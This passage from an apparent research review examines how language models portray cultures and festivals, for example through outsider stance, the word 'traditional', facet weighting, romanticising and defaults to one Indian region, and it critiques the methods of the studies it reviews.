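The researchers also used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. They allowed only one topic per country, so the result is close to a list of frequent words for each country. "Traditional" was among the top five words for China, Mexico, Russia, Zambia, the United Arab Emirates and Papua New Guinea. The top five for the United States included "think" but not "traditional".

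### "Traditional", and explanations in brackets

Researchers had already noticed the word "traditional" in the output of older models. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral to complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, clothing, music and exercise, and collected 100 completions for each combination.

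Linguists call a form "marked" when it signals a departure from what people take to be normal, as "male nurse" does. Li and colleagues counted two kinds of marker. One was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The completion "couscous and Merguez sausages" had neither marker.

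Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name. Mistral's completions had the fewest markers of either kind for English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries. Bracketed explanations were most common for Eastern European, Middle Eastern and African countries. Li and colleagues concluded that the models treated some cultures as their users' own and others as unfamiliar to their users.

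The prompt's wording can't explain the difference between countries. A person is more likely to say "My neighbor is Algerian" outside Algeria, so the prompt itself suggests an outsider, but "My neighbor is Swedish" does the same for Sweden and produced fewer markers.

The two studies' results differ for Latin America. It was among the least marked regions in *CULTURE-GEN*, but in the interviews, Mexico and Cuba had average outsider shares of about 61 per cent, close to Zambia's. *CULTURE-GEN* tested older models, and completing a sentence about a neighbour's dinner is a very different task from interviewing a dancer in Havana. A model may also treat Mexican food as needing no explanation and still write about Mexico as a visitor would, so counting words like "traditional" and judging stance can't substitute for each other.

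### How far the interview results reach

It is risky to apply these percentages to current models. Wan and colleagues published the final paper in July 2026, but the models that wrote the scripts date from around 2024, and the judge came out in early 2025. Four of the five script-writing models have only seven or eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models behind today's leading assistants. Size alone did not remove the gap, though, since GPT-4o had the second widest.

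No one appears to have repeated the interview test on newer models. The nearest recent work is *Computational Orientalism* (2026), which scores GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B on how they write about the Middle East. It tests whether models built in non-Western institutions, with training data in regional languages, produce less Orientalist text. Its task differs from the interview test, and its models are no newer.

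The judge is another weak point. The students checked 100 scripts, spread evenly over the ten countries, so they saw only ten American ones, all written by GPT-4o. Some of the questions the paper presents as insider questions could also easily come from a visitor, such as one that asks an American how they define American culture, given the diversity they have seen across different states. If the judge, an American company's model, tends to classify such questions as an insider's, the US figures will be too low. Random mistakes by the judge, though, would be more likely to narrow the gap than to create one of 50 points.

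The yes-or-no question also puts every script into one of two groups, although many interviews must contain questions that anyone could ask. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), which allowed a neutral verdict in its evaluation, found that prompting in Chinese moved the bias towards East Asian perspectives without removing it. The InsideOut prompts were all in English, so the same models might sound more like insiders in China if prompted in Chinese.

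English could justify part of the gap, because a reporter working in English is more likely to be a local in Ohio than in Moscow. But this doesn't explain the result for Papua New Guinea, where English is an official language and the outsider share was the highest.

The biggest limitation for this report is the interview task. An interviewer has to speak as either an insider or an outsider, and one of the four prompts calls the interviewer a news correspondent, a job that often involves reporting from abroad. An explanation given in reply to "What is Obon?" has no narrator, so the signs of an insider's or outsider's stance are fainter, and some may be rare. For example, replies in the LocQA test hardly ever explained a local answer by comparing it with the United States.

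### When an outsider's explanation is right

A reader who has never heard of Obon needs to know that it is a Buddhist festival at which Japanese families honour their ancestors. Someone who grew up with it might not think to mention this. On this view, writing as an outsider is not a fault, and a model that wrote about every festival as an insider would be useless to most people who ask.

Outsiders can also see things that insiders miss. Ethnographers, who study communities by spending time in them, are commonly advised to try to become insiders. Stroup and Goode argue in *On the Outside Looking In* that in undemocratic countries, an outsider may be better placed to identify unspoken rules and assumptions, while an insider role can encourage conformity with the regime's own account. The Indian government's rosy note on Diwali was also an official insider account, though festivals are a gentler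 subject.

Wan and colleagues largely accept the objection. They define fairness as a consistent stance, whether insider or outsider, so a model that wrote all 4,000 interviews as an outsider would have a gap of zero. The revisions they tested narrowed the gap largely by making the American interviewers outsiders too. By this standard, GPT-4o's outsider share of 73 per cent for Papua New Guinea is a fault only because the American share is 6.5 per cent.

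Consistency is a reasonable rule when the model knows nothing about the reader. When it does know something, its stance should depend on how familiar the practice is to that reader. A reader in Lagos may need an explanation of Thanksgiving but not of a Yoruba naming ceremony, while a reader in Ohio may need the reverse. The five models' scripts would suit an American audience fairly well, but the prompts never specified one. For someone in Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, the same scripts explain practices the reader already knows and don't explain the foreign ones.

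Explaining a term is also different from the other habits that come with an outsider stance. "Harira (a rich lentil soup)" helps readers who don't know the dish and barely slows an Algerian reader. Li and colleagues count both this and "traditional Algerian cuisine" as signs that a model treats a culture as foreign, but only the second is a poor description for every reader, because it doesn't name a dish.

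Some outsider questions also carry assumptions that a beginner would be better off without. In one of the Pakistani interviews, the reporter remarks on "a delicate balance between preserving tradition and embracing modernity". Wan and colleagues trace this to an old story in which every country moves from tradition to modernity and the West has already done so. *Computational Orientalism* describes a similar pattern, in which Western frameworks pass as plain analysis while other knowledge is labelled "cultural". Qadri and colleagues mean this kind of distortion when they criticise an "outsiders gaze" in AI-made pictures of South Asia.

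Religious claims are harder to word. A devout family might say "The goddess Lakshmi visits clean, well-lit homes on Diwali night," but "Many Hindus believe that Lakshmi visits" is more accurate for a mixed audience. The cautious wording is a problem only if the model doesn't use it for other religions too, for example if it writes that Hindus believe Lakshmi visits their homes but states as fact that Jesus rose from the dead on Easter Sunday.

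## What a description selects and when it romanticises

A model that has picked a culture and a standpoint still has to choose which features to mention. A short description of Japan can be mostly about temples, food or manners. To judge such choices, researchers need to know which features the people described would put first, so a team at Google began by asking them.

### Weights from people and weights from models

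In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) compared what people consider important in their own culture with what models mention about it. The data on people's views come from a survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries, which van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*. Respondents were asked to name, in their own words, the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. *Cultural Authenticity* uses the answers from nine of the countries, which had 4,132 respondents in total.

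The model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets of culture, such as cuisine, events and religious rituals, with a further label for anything that did not fit. In a check of 258 labelled answers, 97 per cent of the labels were accurate. Each facet's weight for a country was its share of that country's labels.

| Facet | Brazil | France | India | Japan | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
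| Architecture and physical spaces | 31.7% | 35.7% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 45.2% |
| Social practices and customs | 18.3% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 11.9% | 14.2% |
| Cuisine | 10.8% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 11.6% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Religious rituals | 3.0% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Events, including festivals | 7.5% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

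To measure which facets the models mention, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro expand a few questions from earlier research into 85 versions of a request for information about a country. They sent each version five times to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave 425 replies per country from each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed every facet each reply mentioned. A facet's weight was the number of replies that mentioned it, divided by the total number of mentions of all facets.

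The researchers compared the two sets of weights using correlation and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match got worse as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini showed no such trend. It matched the survey best in six countries, and GPT-4o did best in France, Italy and Mexico. Claude consistently had the lowest scores.

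Nine countries are a small sample for identifying a trend, and a low cosine similarity can reflect how people answered the survey as well as how accurately a model describes their views. A model that gave all 11 facets equal weight everywhere would score about 0.71 for Brazil and 0.50 for Japan, because the Japanese answers are more concentrated on one facet. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because it doesn't closely follow distance from the United States. Italy, for example, would score only 0.54.

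### Why the models' errors look alike

Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues calculated each model's error for each country and facet by subtracting the survey's weight from the model's weight. The errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.97. The researchers conclude that the models share a systemic bias, and that switching from one to another would do almost nothing to fix it.

Subtracting the survey's figures from the models' weights could by itself produce most of this agreement. According to the paper, the models' weights are balanced across the facets, so each weight must be near an even share of 9 per cent. The survey's figure for Japanese architecture is 56 per cent. If one model gave it 8 per cent and another gave it 11, their errors would be −48 and −45. These errors look almost identical because both weights are far below the survey's figure, even though the second model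 gave architecture over a third more weight than the first.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let $v$ be the survey's weights and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the weights of two models. Suppose that the models' departures from an even share are equally large on average, but have nothing to do with each other or with the survey. The correlation between the errors $u_1 - v$ and $u_2 - v$ is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

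where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the survey's weights and $\sigma_u$ that of each model's weights. Across the nine countries and 11 facets, the survey's weights have a standard deviation of about 12.6 percentage points. If the models' weights had one of 2.2 points, so that most lay between about 7 and 11 per cent, *r* would be 0.97. With 4 points it would still be 0.91.

The models probably do share some habits, since they were trained on much of the same web text, but this method would give a correlation of 0.97 whether they did or not. A fairer test would be to correlate the models' weights with one another without subtracting the survey first.

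The paper's figures for single facets are a little more informative. The average correlation fell to 0.82 when the paper compared errors across countries one facet at a time, and it was only 0.35 for events, which include festivals. The survey's weights for sports and fashion vary even less between countries than those for events, so the subtraction should produce little agreement there. Yet the paper found that the models clearly differed only on events. This suggests that the models really do agree to some extent about when to mention sport or clothes, and much less about when to mention festivals.

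### Where the 45 per cent comes from

The survey's heavy weight on architecture drives all of these results, and part of it comes from counting people's answers and models' replies differently. Under the printed labelling instructions, each survey answer gets the one category that fits it best. Some answers in the paper's examples have several labels, but the paper's percentages are consistent with one label per person. Brazil's percentages, for instance, convert to whole numbers that add up to 464, the number of Brazilians who took part.

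A person who named a temple, a dish and a festival would therefore have added to only one facet, while a model's reply that mentioned all three added to three. When a reply counts towards every facet it mentions, no facet can get a large share of mentions unless replies cover very few facets. Architecture could reach 45 per cent of all mentions only if the average reply covered no more than about two facets. This way of counting also ignores emphasis, as the researchers acknowledge, so four paragraphs on temples count the same as one sentence on cricket.

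The requests widened the gap further. People had to say what mattered most, whereas one of the requests to the models was "Tell me everything you know about" the country. Only about a fifth of the 85 versions of the requests mentioned culture. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues reasonably defend the broad wording as closer to what users ask, but it also invites broad answers, so the models' even weights may reflect how the requests were worded.

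The survey's wording may also have encouraged people to name buildings. "Artifacts" comes first in the question and suggests objects, and many people answered with landmarks such as the Berlin Wall, the Colosseum or the 63 Building in Seoul. Asked earlier in the survey what "culture" meant, people mentioned language, traditions, beliefs and the arts. When they had to pick the three parts of their identity that mattered most to their culture, 48 per cent included religion or tradition, more than any other option. The two results give very different impressions of what people value, though they don't contradict each other, because buildings were not among the options. The survey did not include a version of the question without "artifacts", so the size of the word's effect is unknown.

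Some religious answers were also labelled only as architecture. An Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, two of the most important sites in Hinduism, and the only label was architecture. "Shrines and temples" from Japan received the same label, as did an Italian answer naming the Colosseum and Mount Vesuvius. India's 48 per cent for architecture therefore partly reflects devotion, and its 10 per cent for religious rituals understates how much religion matters.

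Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues' own baseline hardly supports their interpretation of the results as a tourist gaze, in which models emphasise what outsiders find exotic and leave out what locals care about. It was locals who named the sights that visitors photograph, and the models gave such places less weight. Including the four countries left out of the comparison might have changed this result. Nigerians, for example, often named festivals such as New Yam and Osun Osogbo, along with pottery, textiles and the Igbo and Yoruba languages.

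A fuller description is not always a better one. In the survey, 39 per cent of respondents in India said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools, and another 21 per cent were unsure. Respondents in every country mentioned sacred practices and symbols, and one in Cameroon answered "language, ancestral libations". An answer that leaves out a rite may therefore match the wishes of some of the people who perform it.

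### Cities and journeys in older models

*Risks of Cultural Erasure*, an earlier study by Qadri, Davani and colleagues, looked at selection without asking what locals would prefer. It used Google's PaLM to write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. In December 2022, raters in India marked which themes each description contained, such as culture, history or the economy. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia.

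Nearly half of the 50 cities were in Africa or Asia, which makes it less remarkable that seven of the ten highest-scoring cities on the economy were too. Descriptions of African cities were also slightly more likely to mention culture (21 per cent) than the economy (20 per cent). Africa stood out because descriptions of cities on other continents mentioned culture more often, the economy less often, or both.

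The researchers also asked a later model, PaLM 2, which city to visit for a given interest, such as art, museums or "a spiritual journey". None of the 280 answers recommended a city in West, East or Central Africa. South Asian cities appeared in about 25 answers (8.9 per cent), mainly those about a spiritual journey. Varanasi, a Hindu holy city on the Ganges, made up 68 per cent of South Asia's mentions.

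Varanasi is a good suggestion for a spiritual journey. Suggestions for parts of Europe also repeated one city, as they did for South Asia. London accounted for every mention of northern Europe and Paris for 94 per cent of those of western Europe. But European cities came up for many interests, while a person who liked architecture, history or museums would rarely have been sent to India, despite its Mughal tombs and the great museum in Kolkata.

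These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one model and one developer service, both long since replaced. The sample of 25 answers is also too small for a precise percentage. Nobody seems to have repeated the travel test on current assistants, so it is unclear whether they still present India mostly as a place for self-discovery.

### Telling romance from praise

Sending every spiritual seeker to Varanasi is selective. The description romanticises the city when it makes it sound holier or more timeless than its residents would. Praise alone isn't romanticising. Most people who light lamps at Diwali would agree that the lamps are beautiful, but they might not agree that the festival has stayed unchanged for thousands of years or that it unites the whole neighbourhood.

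Counting admiring words will therefore catch too much, including language models' general habit of writing warmly about nearly everything. For example, many image generators use a language model to expand the user's request before they draw anything. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected these expansions from three commercial systems in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. Given only the words "a couple", Google's Imagen 4 added a beach at sunset and a "warm golden glow", though no foreign culture was involved.

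Urman and colleagues used 280 everyday prompts, first in English with no place named and then for 31 combinations of language and place. Before looking for words distinctive to each place, they removed "breathtaking", "spectacular", "pristine" and "charming", because the systems added such words everywhere. This is sensible for finding stereotypes, but it also removes evidence about whether some places got more of this praise than others.

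The details that remained show how a description can romanticise a place by what it selects, without praising it. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", the older system DALL-E 3 described a runner on the banks of the Nile with the pyramids looming behind, in a scene that "blends wellness, heritage, and natural beauty". The words most distinctive of India included "kurta", "sari", "marigold", "rickshaw" and "temple". India has all of these things, but it also has office blocks and running tracks.

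This habit also affected descriptions of Western places. The expansions for the United States stayed closest to those with no place named, but the researchers' measure of flattening was highest for Switzerland and the Nordic contexts. There, 77 to 96 per cent of expansions contained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet", whatever the topic. Even a lawyer in Helsinki might be described standing in front of snow-dusted buildings.

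Rettberg and Wigers (2025) make a similar comparison for fiction in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In a typical story, the main character lives in or returns to a small community, finds that people have lost touch with their heritage, and reconnects them with it by organising an event. In one Ghanaian story, smartphones and the city distract young people until a festival revives the village. The American stories have much the same plot, set in a small town.

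The model's stories are nostalgic about every country, including the United States, so someone who read only the Ghanaian ones might wrongly conclude that it romanticises Africa in particular. But the nostalgia takes different forms. The words "village" and "spirit" are common in the stories for many countries and rare in the American ones, which contain nothing supernatural. The Norwegian stories do have forest spirits, so here too the difference is not simply between Western and non-Western countries.

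Another study of fiction did find such a line. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rooein and colleagues found in 2025 that models' stories about non-Western children tended to stress traditional themes over modern ones. Ouyang and colleagues generated some 350,000 children's stories, covering 27 nationalities and eight languages, but they mainly analysed differences between boys and girls. Fiction is also weak evidence about models' explanations, because readers expect a bedtime story to be rosier than an encyclopedia.

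### Direct measures of exotic language

*Othering and low status framing of immigrant cuisines in US restaurant reviews* (2023) offers a way to separate exotic language from praise, using reviews written by people. It measured how far Yelp reviews presented food as exotic, authentic or typical of a culture, and compared cuisines while controlling for the restaurant's star rating and prices, the length of the review, and the neighbourhood's income and racial diversity. Reviews still presented Asian and Latin American food as more exotic than non-immigrant food, but they did not do this for European immigrant food. Because the comparison controls for star ratings, differences in ratings can't explain the result.

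The study of writing suggestions by Agarwal and colleagues has no comparable control. They coded Indian participants' essays for exoticism and found that essays written with GPT-4o's help often called food "rich", "flavorful" and "aromatic". They did not code the American essays in the same way, so the model may have described American food just as effusively. Their example also shows how hard exoticism is to code. The writer of the biryani essay without AI calls nutmeg an "exotic" ingredient and says the dish "tastes divine", yet the researchers highlighted only the AI-assisted essay as exoticising. They may well be right, because the unaided writer also gives the dish's regional style and Mughal origin, but a coder using a list of suspicious words could easily have picked the wrong essay.

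*Computational Orientalism* scores exoticism in text from 0 (absent) to 3 (the whole reply is organised around it). Across 140 conversations per model about the Middle East, GPT-4 averaged 1.04 and Falcon3-7B averaged 1.63. Exoticism was the lowest of the study's seven scores for both models. Scores for treating Western ways of analysing the region as neutral were far higher, at about 2.5.

The scores do not establish that the models romanticised only a little. They combine descriptions that make a region seem enchanting with descriptions that make it seem deficient, on the theory that both place it outside Western reason. A reply could therefore get the same score for describing mystical deserts as for describing backward politics. Many of the questions were also about power, security and political change, which give little occasion to romanticise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone assigned the scores,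 and no independent human coders checked them.

Research on images has gone further than research on text in treating exoticism as a distinct fault. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary national stereotypes and looks for it in sets of 25 Stable Diffusion images per prompt, with DALL-E 3 images for comparison. Studies of text more often count words such as "traditional". Li and colleagues found far more of these words in GPT-4's output than in that of two smaller models, with the most for favourite music and among the fewest for exercise routines. But "traditional" is often accurate, and counting it can't show whether a description exaggerates a practice's age.

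No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much models romanticise real festivals or exercises when explaining them. Indian readers have marked clichés in models' stories, but clichés aren't always flattering, so counting them doesn't measure romanticising. A direct test would ask a model about Diwali, Obon, Christmas and Thanksgiving in the same words, and have people who celebrate each one mark every claim that makes it sound older, holier or more harmonious than they know it to be. If the model romanticised Christmas as much as Diwali, the cause would be its general way of writing rather than its treatment of non-Western festivals.

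## Festivals and their regional forms, names and dates

Flattening is easier to measure than romanticising, because festivals differ from place to place in ways that researchers can check. Diwali's date, customs and story all vary. Sircar (2024) writes in the Hindustan Times article *In the many Diwalis plural core of a faith* that people in southern India celebrate Deepavali on the night before the North's main Diwali and hardly mention Rama's return. Bengalis call that night Bhoot Chaturdashi and put 14 lamps around the house to keep away restless ancestral ghosts. Some families in western Bengal drive out Alakshmi, the unlucky elder sister of the goddess Lakshmi, before they invite Lakshmi in and worship Kali.

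The Press Information Bureau's list of Diwali legends includes the return of King Bali, which people in Maharashtra celebrate. But the note's day-by-day account describes only one pattern, with the third day as the highlight and one sentence on the second. If Sircar is right about the South, the second day is the main celebration in Chennai.

The name Diwali covers several festivals. Related harvest festivals, however, have different names in different parts of India, such as Pongal in the south and Lohri in the north, both celebrated in January. Customs also differ by region. People in the south hold a bull-taming contest called jallikattu, and people in central India fly kites. An answer that calls one of these "the Indian harvest festival" leaves out the others, but it is also wrong to treat them all as the same event under local names.

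### Five regions, five people in each

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tried to measure how much everyday customs vary within India and whether models know about the differences. For their benchmark, INDICA, they divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central regions. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit five people from each region who had spent most of their lives there.

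In October and November 2025, each participant answered the same 611 open questions, such as what people in their region most often give to new parents. A region had a consensus if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o assessed this first, and two of the researchers checked every case. The researchers kept the 515 questions on which at least one region had a consensus. Festivals and rituals was the largest of the eight subjects, with 109 questions.

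Only 1.8 per cent of the festival questions had the same answer in all five regions, the lowest rate for any subject. Food had the next lowest rate at 6 per cent, and traffic and transport had the highest at 22.6 per cent.

The paper's best-known figure, 39.4 per cent agreement, isn't comparable with the 1.8 per cent for festivals (2 out of 109), because the two have different bases. All five regions had a consensus on 132 questions, and their answers matched on 52 of these, or 39.4 per cent. (An appendix table gives 49 out of 106, or 46 per cent.) The rates for single subjects also count questions on which at least one region had no consensus. Calculated that way, the rate for the whole benchmark is 52 out of 515, or about 10 per cent.

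With such small groups, even a widespread custom can easily miss the threshold. If a share $p$ of the people in a region would give a particular answer, the chance that at least four of five participants give it is

$$P = 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If 80 per cent of people in every region share a custom, the chance $P$ of a consensus on it in any one region is 0.74, and the chance of a consensus in all five regions is $0.74^5$, or about 22 per cent. If 90 per cent of people share it, the chance of a consensus in all five is still only about 65 per cent.

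The type of question may partly explain why festivals came last. A question about which side of the road people drive on has only two possible answers, but five neighbours asked what they offer to deities could give five true ones. The researchers also counted festivals as the same only if their names matched exactly. The threshold doesn't explain the result, because it was the same for every subject.

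In the paper's example, people in the North, South and Central regions name Diwali as their main festival, while those in the East name Durga Puja and those in the West name Ganesh Chaturthi. People in the East and West may still celebrate Diwali, since Indians can share a festival but disagree about how important it is and what to do on the day. In a 2019–2020 Pew Research Center survey, 95 per cent of India's Hindus said they celebrated Diwali, as did 98 per cent of Jains, 90 per cent of Sikhs, 79 per cent of Buddhists, 31 per cent of Christians and 20 per cent of Muslims.

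INDICA's regional categories also obscure differences within regions. Kerala and Tamil Nadu, for example, both count as South India but have different languages and festivals. The researchers did not analyse answers by religion or caste, and they acknowledge that recruiting through Prolific may favour English speakers with internet access. An answer on which four southerners agree could therefore still miss differences within the South.

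### Half marks for saying too much

Madhusudan and colleagues used these answers to test eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added the region to each question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" This produced 1,630 questions, one for each regional consensus, and each model answered each one 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash also judged each reply correct, partly correct or incorrect. Its marks matched those of human checkers in 87 to 88 per cent of a sample of 200.

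The models were fully correct in 13.4 to 20.9 per cent of replies. The paper's summary gives this as their accuracy, which makes them look worse than they were, because another 61 to 75 per cent of replies were partly correct and only 11 to 18 per cent were incorrect. If each partly correct reply earns half a mark, all eight models score between 49.5 and 52.6 per cent.

Many of the partly correct replies lost half a mark for saying too much. The judge was instructed to withhold full marks from any reply that added information missing from the participants' answer, even if it was true. The researchers examined 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct replies and found that 89 added information, one left some out and ten did both. If that sample is typical, about 81 per cent of all Claude's replies either matched the participants' answer or added to it.

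That figure is probably too generous, because the researchers' "saying too much" category includes some poor answers. One question was which religious holidays in West India require people to avoid certain colours. Participants said that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. Claude replied that people avoid black on new-moon days and during mourning, and white during festivals. It added that some communities also avoid black on Tuesdays and Saturdays. Claude's answer is longer than the participants' answer but doesn't clearly include it.

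The marking scheme is a poor measure of whether models flatten variation in a practice, because it can penalise them for mentioning that variation. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly replied that students usually stay in one classroom while teachers move between rooms, but lost half a mark for adding that students move in some secondary schools. A reply about Pongal that mentioned a different custom in some families would also lose half a mark. However, the models were told to answer in one brief sentence, so some of the lost marks were for ignoring that instruction.

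The scores hardly varied by region. The models were fully correct slightly more often for the North and Central regions, but with half marks included, every region scored between 49 and 54 per cent. The models did worst on clothing and finance, even though participants in different regions agreed least about festivals. This suggests that regional variation alone doesn't make a subject hard for models when the question names the region.

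### Which region stands for India

Madhusudan and colleagues tested which region the models default to by asking questions that did not name a region. They used 79 questions for which answers differed among at least three regions, and made each answer an option. For example, the options for the gift to new parents were jewellery (North), bangles (South), clothes (East and West) and sweets (Central), but the regions were not shown. Each model answered every question 30 times, with the options in random order.

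| Region | Questions with a consensus, out of 515 | Average share of models' choices | Choices compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 348 | 26.9% | 1.37 times |
| North | 326 | 23.7% | 1.21 times |
| South | 326 | 18.5% | 0.88 times |
| East | 276 | 15.2% | 0.82 times |
| West | 354 | 15.0% | 0.73 times |

All eight models chose the Central and North answers more often than chance would predict. The paper's summary puts the excess at 30 to 40 per cent, which is right for Central India but too high for the North, where the average was 21 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the East's answers exactly as often as chance would predict, and every model chose the West's answers less often than chance.

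The evidence for this default is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The tests treat each model's 2,370 choices as independent, though they come from only 79 questions. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, the repeats would add no information, and the test statistic would have to be divided by 30. The largest, 209 for Qwen3-VL, would fall to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Models vary their answers, so this correction is probably too severe, but 79 questions are still a small sample. All eight models leaned the same way, but this adds little evidence because they answered the same questions.

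The models may also have been choosing the most widespread custom, which would be a sensible way to answer a question about India. This would favour Central India, whose answers matched the North's and the West's more often than any other two regions' answers matched each other. However, it should also have favoured the West, whose answers the models chose least.

Madhusudan and colleagues blame the training data. They point out that Hindi, spoken mainly in the North and Central regions, has 10 to 100 times as much text on the web as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. Models also split words in less common languages into smaller, less meaningful fragments, which makes it harder to learn from the little text available. They add that Hindi media and Bollywood dominate portrayals of India at home and abroad. They did not test any of these explanations, and the last fits the results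 poorly because Bollywood is based in Mumbai, which is in the neglected West.

Only 18 of the 79 questions concerned festivals and rituals, and the published shares combine all eight subjects, so they don't show whose festivals a model treats as Indian. *DIWALI* (2025), a dataset named after the festival, provides some evidence from another task, in which models adapted texts to an Indian setting. It identified the state or territory associated with each Indian item the models introduced, and found that the models favoured some places over others for food and for 16 other kinds of item.

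The same work points out that a text about a festival needs more than the right name. For people from Bengal, Durga Puja may bring to mind "pandal hopping", which means touring the temporary structures that house images of the goddess. A story that changed Christmas to Durga Puja but kept the family at home around a tree would still describe Christmas customs.

Regional gaps also occur in Western countries. *CARTE* (Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and found that performance differed between regions.

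### Customs with few written sources

Some customs belong to a single village or community, so a regional consensus would miss them. Anthropologists call these "little traditions", in contrast to the "great traditions" that elites wrote down and spread across a civilisation. Lathmar Holi, a form of Holi found only in certain parts of India, is a little tradition, while Holi itself is a great one. People pass on little traditions mostly by word of mouth, in songs and stories, so models have less text about them to learn from.

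Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025), in *Through the Prism of Culture*, wrote 12 scenarios about little traditions after discussions with sociologists. In each scenario, the answer that fits the dominant culture would be wrong. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which are now old, to make a choice and explain it briefly.

The models often chose the correct answer but explained it incorrectly. Gemini did best, with ten correct choices out of 12, but only five of its explanations were correct. GPT-4o had seven correct choices and five correct explanations, and GPT-4o-mini had four and two. With only 12 scenarios, one answer changes a score by about eight percentage points. Many questions offered only two options, so some correct choices may have been guesses.

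Most of the scenarios concern caste, kinship or marriage, but a few involve festivals and rites. In one, a student is upset to see Brahmins eating meat in a Durga Puja pandal in West Bengal. All five models correctly treated this as normal there, although Brahmins in most of India are vegetarian. Chhikara and colleagues think this scenario was easier because it named both the caste and the place.

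In another scenario, a visitor to Tripura, in north-eastern India, watches villagers marry two frogs to bring rain and wonders whether a friend is playing a joke. Four models replied that the ritual was real, but none could give its name, Bhekuli Biyah. The researchers set the scenario in Tripura, but in a hint they added in a later test, they called the ritual a local tradition of Assam.

These hints specified which tradition or region to consider, and they usually helped. Llama's correct choices rose from 7 to 11 and its correct explanations from 3 to 10. Some hints nearly revealed the answer, though, such as one to consider bride price in a scenario about which family had paid for a wedding.

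Asking in the local language mostly made the answers worse. Without hints, Gemini's correct choices fell from ten to six, while GPT-4o's score stayed the same. People who ask about a village rite in the local language may therefore get worse answers than people who ask in English.

### Fire festivals in pictures

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest repeating their survey in China, where they expect festivals to range from Cantonese lion dances to torch festivals in the southwest. Nobody appears to have done this yet, but a small test of image recognition included the torch festivals. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 pictures of fires: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western festivals and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. The prompt asked the models to name the "cultural event or tradition" in every picture, including the emergencies.

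| Festival | Place | Average share of pictures that the models named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 84% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 64% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 41% |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 31% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 21% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 2% |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 2% |
| Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people | China | 0% |

The results fit a difference in how famous the festivals are better than the bias towards the West that Yu and colleagues infer. The models did as badly on Scotland's Samhuinn as on Iran's Sadeh, and better on Peru's Inti Raymi than on either. The scores are also not very reliable. Those for Guy Fawkes Night are all multiples of a third, which suggests that there were only three pictures of it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly identifies Huobajie, but the results give it a score of zero for that festival.

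The wrong answers are better evidence of a Western default. When unsure, the smallest model tended to guess Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. Five of the nine models also mistook an emergency for a festival, each time a Western one, much as the writing assistant always suggested Christmas first. The wording of the prompt encouraged such mistakes, but the models still recognised 70 to 100 per cent of the emergencies.

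One of the larger models called a picture of Huobajie a "bonfire festival". The label is correct but leaves out the Yi people, so someone who saw only the label couldn't look up whose festival it was or why they light the fires.

### Working out the date

Many festivals, including Diwali, follow calendars that don't line up with the Gregorian calendar. The Islamic year has 12 lunar months and is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan gradually moves through all the seasons.

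*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested whether models could convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka, India's national calendar. Some of the 37,380 questions were about ordinary dates, and others asked when a festival such as Chinese New Year would fall a few years later. The questions covered 21 festivals from four calendars, but no Hindu festivals.

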